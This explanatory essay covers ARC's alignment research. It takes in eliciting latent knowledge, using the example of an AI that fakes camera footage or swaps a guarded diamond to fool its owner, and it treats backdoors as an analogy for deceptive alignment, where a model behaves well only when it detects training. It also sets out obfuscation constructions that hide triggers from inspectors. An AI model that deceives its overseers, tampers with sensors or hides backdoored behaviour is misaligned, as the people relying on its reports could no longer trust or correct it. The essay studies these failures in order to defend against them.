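Christiano and colleagues illustrated the method with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but cannot follow what the machinery does. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they rated highest.

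Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or feed the camera a false picture. The owner would approve them because the video would look fine. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is to train the AI to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in situations they cannot follow.

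The counterexample consists of two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Both give the same answers in every situation that people understand, but if a theft is invisible on camera, only the direct translator reports it. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

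To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues assumed that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. No real neural network is that simple, but they thought the assumption was fair because a worst-case method should also work on an AI whose reasoning is simple.

They counted a failure only if the AI understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. A solution also had to require only slightly more computation than training the same AI without a reporter, since developers might otherwise not use it.

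### Three attempts to favour the honest reporter

One proposal is to get better training answers by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits flaw 9. The observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

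But training could produce a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws. It would match the operator's answers and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants might teach people such facts. However, training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it, as with networks that predict how proteins fold. People could then never catch up using a reasonable amount of computation.

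A second proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator needs a full model of how people reason, while the direct translator is more like a dictionary. Suppose the simulator takes a billion parameters and the translator ten million, so the penalty favours the translator. The simulator's size depends only on the people it imitates, but the translator has to cover the predictor's concepts. If a much larger predictor needs a translator a thousand times as large, that translator has ten billion parameters and the penalty favours the simulator.

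The third uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor can calculate that a robber has taken the diamond before it finishes predicting the video, whereas the human simulator needs the predicted video. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for each of the predictor's calculations that must finish before the reporter can answer.

Christiano and colleagues answered with the example of a careful robber, who first makes the camera show a safe diamond indefinitely and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or the owner is sure to think so will finish earlier than an honest one. If that shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

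Every other proposal in the report also had a counterexample, though Christiano and colleagues thought some of these were weak. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to withstand every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples for the main families of winning proposals. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC's researchers, but they had already considered most of the approaches.

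Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help more than answers based on a human's mistaken beliefs. But the reporter could pass on information through its choice of words, even if its answers were false. A choice between two equivalent phrasings carries one bit, so twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages. The Alignment Research Center gave proposals with this weakness only an honourable mention, because it thought such channels almost always exist.

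Better versions limited the wording and required answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter might then hide information in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC judged that this counterexample required an extra pessimistic assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only against this counterexample.

Another winning idea was to train a series of gradually stronger predictors and adapt the reporter a little each time. It resembled an optimistic view, which ARC said was common among machine learning researchers, that an AI trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later update is small. In the counterexample, a stronger predictor starts to represent the world in an entirely new way. Extending the translator to cover the new representation would take a large change, and adding a human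 simulator for that part might take a smaller one.

### Comparison with a contamination theorem

| | Contamination theorem | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the worst case | an adversary who chooses the outliers | the way of thinking that training happens to produce |
| Limits on it | a share ε of the points, plus a stated condition on the inliers | it must not contradict what researchers know about the world or machine learning |
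| Success | a proof that the error stays below some bound | no counterexample after a long search, followed by experiments |
| Who decides | anyone who can check the proof | the researchers, who judge whether each story is plausible |

Two reporters can give identical answers in training, just as the same contaminated data can fit two different means, so training on those answers cannot distinguish the honest one. The questions that people can answer with certainty differ from the verified points in semi-verified learning, which must be a fair sample of the good data. People can verify only the easy questions, and the two reporters disagree only on hard ones.

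In mean estimation, the bound on ε, the fraction of corrupted data, limits how far the adversary can move the answer. ELK has no such fraction. Even if every training answer is correct, so that ε is zero, the reporter may still mislead its owner later. The closest equivalent to ε is the total penalty on a reporter, because training tends to find the reporter with the lowest penalty. Many proposals therefore try to make the human simulator larger or slower than the translator. ARC's researchers were still trying to construct the kind of limit on the adversary that a contamination theorem assumes.

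Christiano's theory papers of 2014 and 2016 proved bounds that hold whatever dishonest users do. His alignment research in 2021 had a similar aim but lacked the definitions needed for a proof.

### Objections and replies

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm must go badly wrong under some conditions. He called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. In *My research methodology* he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives every plausible story, an estimate he based on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". His main argument was that theorists surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they cannot. The 2016 work on robust means fits that pattern, with algorithms that nearly match the lower bounds. But that work began with exact definitions, and Christiano admitted that the vagueness of his own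 problem was a reason for more doubt.

Others objected that no neural network thinks like the ones in Christiano's stories. He replied that a method that fails for simple reasoning is unlikely to work for messy reasoning, because he had seen no proposal that depends on messiness to succeed. The Alignment Research Center concedes on its website that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

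The history of robust statistics partly supports the objection. The 2016 algorithms got around the hardness of computing the Tukey median by assuming well-behaved inliers, and real networks might have some equally helpful property. Christiano's method allows for this, because a researcher who is stuck may add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. But someone first has to find an assumption that is both true and useful, which may take experiments. Christiano favoured doing theory and experiments in parallel, partly because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

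It is also unclear when a failure story is plausible enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the method, asked Christiano about this. Critics had noticed by about 2016 that one of Christiano's favourite proposals might fail to translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later reason for looking beyond that proposal was mostly a clearer version of the same objection, and wondered what had changed.

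Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. He also said that he had been able to tell failure stories about the proposal almost from the start, and that there is no clear boundary between a large change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. The rule therefore does not determine when to move on, and two careful researchers could apply it differently. ARC had the same difficulty with the contest and reported many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves.

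Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked why Christiano's own comparison with cryptography did not make him more pessimistic about alignment. Cryptographers have had precise definitions for decades, yet attackers still break systems with security proofs. Christiano replied that someone with his background could quickly describe attacks that the proof for almost any real system does not cover, so the gaps are usually visible to anyone who looks. He thought people leave them open mainly because they do not care enough about security.

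This answer is only partial, because a gap may be easy to see once someone asks the right question, but ARC has to think of the question before the AI is built. A guarantee can also be true without covering the harm, as with contamination theorems and backdoors. Christiano did not expect a literal proof of safety. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would also want researchers to test it with hostile inputs and with deliberately worsened versions of the training process.

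### Critics who wanted more alarm, and critics who wanted less

Some readers found Christiano too optimistic. His post originally described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange kind of failure. One reader called this description "bizarre", arguing that strongly optimising almost any goal leads to such misalignment by default, and feared that newcomers would think only unusual code could cause it. Another compared AI to bridges, saying that most physically possible designs would collapse but that people who bet on real bridges staying up would win. The first reader replied that engineers can at least sketch a bridge that stands, while nobody could yet sketch an AI that avoids such misalignment.

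Christiano rewrote the sentence but kept his view. He compared the failure to opening a compressed file and having the computer start sending every keystroke to a stranger. Insecure software may do this by default, he argued, but careful programmers should be able to prevent it. He agreed that he was more hopeful than his critic about new alignment techniques, but said they disagreed more because he thought improvised methods might work long enough for early AI systems to transform the situation.

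He also said that he spent much of his time trying to make people in machine learning more worried, and that they rejected even weaker versions of his critic's arguments. Christiano and colleagues reported that many machine learning researchers they had spoken to doubted theoretical work on alignment because it lacks good feedback and is only tenuously connected to real risks. They shared many of these concerns, but argued that their game supplies feedback, since a counterexample either defeats a proposal or does not.

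Both reports are second-hand, and neither identifies a researcher who studied the method and rejected it. The complaints are more about theory without data and the case for AI risk than about planning for the worst. Some machine learning researchers took up the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits ARC with identifying it and considers how to recover what trained models know. People who read about alignment also responded warmly, and many of the objections to the 2021 post came from readers who wanted the method to succeed.

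### Christiano and ARC in 2026

Christiano later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he announced his return as ARC's executive director. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. ARC's research mainly addresses that case.

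He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thought its work might reduce the overall risk of a takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. In 2021 he had mostly argued that safety should not depend on unknown facts, but now he also estimated how likely those facts were to be unfavourable, and defended the work as a gamble worth making alongside others. He still wanted methods that would work even if the most competitive training always produces AI that tries to game its training. He argued that most other approaches rely on developers being able to prevent that by adjusting the training.

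His estimates of the danger rose during the year. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By November he thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1% (interview with Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

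ARC's research has moved partly towards average cases. One of its researchers explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the aim is to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically. Testing a network on sample inputs assumes that it behaves similarly on other inputs, which is false of an AI that behaves well only during tests. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some method of analysis does at least as well as sampling when the results are averaged over networks with random weights. It has such a method for one simple type.

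Trained networks are not random, though, and ARC does not fully understand how to describe the structure that training adds in even one non-trivial case. The vault's owner needs something close to a tool for recognising when an AI's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Work on such a tool was mostly on hold in 2026 because nobody had managed to state the problem as a precise conjecture.

Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. If a network's workings could be hidden that well in its weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms.

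## Backdoor detection as an alignment question with theorems

ARC searched for failure stories without an exact definition of what could go wrong. For one alignment worry, though, its researchers defined the adversary as precisely as statisticians do in the contamination model, and they proved theorems about it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied how to catch a model that behaves well except on rare inputs.

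### A model that behaves well in training

An AI system might cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and do something else when those signs are missing. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. Hilton (2024) discussed the paper in a talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, and said that current methods such as training on human feedback improve average performance well but give no good worst-case guarantees. A deceptive model could score very well on average because the inputs on which it misbehaves hardly ever occur in training.

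A model with a backdoor has the same pattern of behaviour, so Christiano and his co-authors used backdoors as an analogy.

| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| original function | fully cooperative model |
| backdoored function | deceptive model |
| ordinary inputs | training inputs |
| trigger | input that reveals the model is no longer in training |
| attacker | the training process |

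Ordinary training produces a deceptively aligned model without anyone tampering with it, so the backdoor analogy treats training as the adversary. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the basic difficulty is that an adversary without limits always wins, but any particular limit may be unrealistic.

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that inspecting a model before using it can fail to reveal a backdoor. They used a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. No efficient inspector can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to its weights. Christiano and colleagues therefore gave the defender the easier task of deciding whether a single input is the trigger as it arrives.

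### The game

The functions in the game map n-bit strings to 0 or 1, and they all belong to a class that both players know, such as small decision trees.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f\*. It must give a different answer from f at x\*, but the two may differ on at most a share ε of inputs.
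4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender has to say which.

In this game, ε is the share of the function's answers that the attacker may change, not the share of data that is corrupted. The defender receives the function's full description and can draw more random inputs, but the attacker knows the defender's method. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

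Defence is possible only because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input where they disagree, and toss a coin to decide which function to call the original. A defender could not tell from the functions which one had been altered. The same symmetry made it impossible to find the genuine cluster among three identical ones.

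The attacker must also commit to the original function before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original that returns 1 there, then create f\* by moving the 1 to a random input. This would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given the original or f\*, the defender would receive a function with its 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

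### Defence with unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of functions that answer 1 inside an interval of the number line and 0 outside it has VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both, either one or neither of two numbers, but it cannot contain the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. The VC dimension also governs how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class.

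Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of winning lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless guessing does better. If d is 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender's chance is between 98.5% and 99.95%. Defence is reliable when ε is far below 1/d and impossible when it is far above, and in this sense it is as hard as learning.

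The defender wins by learning the function again. With these numbers, the defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function received, and uses them to predict the answer at the suspicious input. The attacker has changed so few answers that, at least four times in five, all 200,000 labels match the original function, and so the prediction reflects that function too. Its error rate on random inputs is at most 0.5%, which applies to the trigger because the trigger was also drawn at random.

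The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the received function's output. A few thousand repetitions make it very unlikely that bad samples decide the vote. The method derives from voting defences against data poisoning, via a 2022 paper by Hanneke and colleagues.

When ε is large, the attacker can use d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker picks a pattern at random as the original and flips the answer at the trigger. Both patterns are equally likely, and the answer at the trigger can't be inferred from the answers at the other inputs.

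### A fast defence for decision trees

The best general learner needs exponential time, but any class with an efficient learner also has an efficient defence, because the defender can use that learner in the same voting scheme. The converse is false. One counterexample is a class whose functions are huge tables of random bits. No efficient algorithm can learn such a table from examples, but any two tables differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a close substitute and the defender needs to do nothing.

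That example is contrived, and decision trees provide a more natural one. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose each input has 40 bits, and all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible inputs are equally likely. The tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change the answers to fewer than one in ten billion inputs, or about 110. The defender counts how many different bits the tree checks for the given input, and flags the input if there are 17 or more.

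False alarms are rare because a leaf behind 17 checks receives at most one input in 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, together they would receive less than 1% of inputs.

The defender also rarely misses a trigger. By the same count, the original tree checks at most 16 bits at the trigger with probability above 99%. If the backdoored tree also checked at most 16, then at most 32 bits would determine both trees' answers, and the trees would disagree on every input that matches the trigger in those bits. There are at least 2⁸ = 256 such inputs, more than the attacker may change. So the backdoored tree has to check more than 16 bits, and the defender catches it.

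This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and it never runs the tree on another input. Learning, by contrast, takes many examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for learning small decision trees from random examples, even when all inputs are equally likely. Their proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

They call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. This approach may be hard to extend to richer classes of functions. For formulas built from AND and OR gates, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but this check can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input. Every gate in it receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so the defender would have to rewrite the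 formula before the check could find anything unusual.

### Classes that can hide their workings

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs, which could also defeat ARC's analysis of finished networks.

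The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and scrambles the program that computes it. After the trigger is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that computes the function everywhere except at the trigger. The attacker then writes the wrong output for the trigger directly into the program and scrambles it again.

If the attacker had written in the right answer, the program would behave exactly like the original, so the scrambling would hide the difference in their code. Changing the right answer to the wrong one is also undetectable, because without the full key the right answer looks random and the wrong one is just as plausible. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even though the attacker has changed one answer out of 2ⁿ.

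A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because ε is far smaller than 1/d. The function's description therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can extract that information. Robust statistics has similar gaps between what the data determine and what a fast algorithm can find. The known gaps there mostly mean that a fast algorithm is less accurate or needs more samples, whereas here an efficient defender fails completely.

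### How well the theorems fit the worry

The result for unlimited defenders seems encouraging at first. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on much more than 1/d of the training inputs, training would probably have exposed and removed the difference. So it is reasonable to assume that ε is small, which is the case where defence works.

But the winning strategy relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model's triggers depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Learning a new model from scratch might also produce another deceptive one, since learning caused the problem. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge this and suspect that the strategy exploits the flaw in their analogy.

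In robust statistics, an analyst can overestimate the contamination fraction and still get a valid guarantee. Assuming a random trigger is riskier, because the real adversary may be able to choose the trigger. The theorems therefore don't show that anyone can detect deceptive alignment, but they identify the missing assumption exactly, which ARC's informal stories could not do.

The impossibility result carries over more easily, but only as a warning. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function, but it does produce networks whose workings people mostly cannot follow, and the Alignment Research Center thinks this looser kind of obfuscation could cause similar problems. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the whole training process. In the circuit construction, anyone who had seen the attacker's secret key could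 easily find the trigger.

ARC proposed several changes to the game for this reason. One gives the defender a record of the attacker's computation, to represent the training process. Another lets the attacker choose the trigger, provided it meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

### Publication and later work

Christiano and colleagues published the paper at the 2025 conference on Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, where theorists reviewed it as theory. Cryptographers were working on a related problem at the same time. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) showed how to remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting the backdoor or seeing the model's code, for functions close to linear or polynomial. They also proved a simple result about robust mean estimation. They presented the work at the Symposium on Theory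 of Computing, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that an attacker who can only poison training labels cannot hide a backdoor as thoroughly as the circuit construction does. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack also fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

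This is somewhat reassuring about deceptive alignment, where the behaviour also comes from training rather than from editing the weights by hand. But Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and a developer who had those would already know the model was deceptive.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had meanwhile turned to estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) explains the purpose with a program that flags catastrophic outputs. Suppose the program flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone who learns from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability by sampling and multiply the three to get 10⁻¹⁸. This takes about three million samples, while waiting for an actual catastrophe would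 take about 10¹⁸.

The method must be mechanistic, a term ARC defines only loosely. Roughly, a mechanistic method may never extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. This rule guards against models that behave well only in tests. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method may count only those hundred inputs and must give 100/2ⁿ, unless it finds a reason for the pattern in the network.

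The average-case form of ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic methods can match sampling, given the same computing time, on average over random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means, the covariances and the higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution.

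For a network with n units per layer and a small enough target error, this method is faster than sampling by a factor of n, up to a constant. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It did especially well on rare events. About 5,700 samples are useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in 5,700, but with the same amount of computation, the new method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that to within 30%.

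The method works less well on deep networks, and with eight hidden layers its most elaborate version was worse than sampling. It also has good guarantees only for random weights, and a trained network may depend on the higher-order patterns that the method leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is much harder, would be to update the estimate after every step of training.

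### Why obfuscation blocks the worst case

A method that is accurate on average over random weights may be badly wrong about a particular network. ARC would like a guarantee for every network, but obfuscation rules out the simplest version. Suppose someone scrambles the weights of a network that outputs 1 on 99% of inputs. A hundred samples are enough to show that it outputs 1 on most inputs, but a mechanistic method cannot generalise from samples, and it can find nothing else to use in the scrambled weights. No efficient mechanistic method that sees only the finished weights can therefore match sampling on every network.

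ARC's worst-case version avoids this problem by supplying an explanation of the network's structure along with the weights. For a scrambled program, this might be the original program or its key. The explanation can be as long as the network itself and doesn't have to make sense to a person. The method has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

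Such an explanation is useful only if someone can find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that a second algorithm could build the explanation during training, in about the same amount of time as the training itself. This would roughly double the computation required, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

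### Interest among theoretical computer scientists

Outsiders can take up these newer problems more easily than ARC's earlier ones. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says the puzzle of the vault and the diamond made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into concrete experiments. One ARC researcher says the center can now hand separate problems to academics who each specialise in a different class of functions. ARC also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote a 2025 paper with John Dunbar on a related ARC conjecture, that surprising behaviour in a computation always has a structural explanation.

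Debate is an older alignment proposal with a basis in complexity theory. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, and asked how hard a question the judge could settle. Obfuscation is a problem here too, because a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that the honest one cannot efficiently find the flaw. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a protocol that avoids this problem under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are.

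Public money has also attracted theorists. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced an international fund of over £15 million. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's research priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with cryptography and computational complexity. According to the UK government, grants can reach £1 million, and the advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote both cryptographic papers on backdoors, and Andrea Lincoln, who had contributed to the early stages of ARC's work on backdoors. The fund also helped pay for ARC's work on random networks.

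The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the AI Security Institute funded 60 of them. This is evidence of wide interest in alignment, but the projects also cover economics and cognitive science, so not all of the researchers are theorists. Some applicants may also have been motivated more by the money than by concern about advanced AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that the fund is modest beside the £59 million that another British agency, ARIA, had committed to its Safeguarded AI programme. The fund was still larger than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before.
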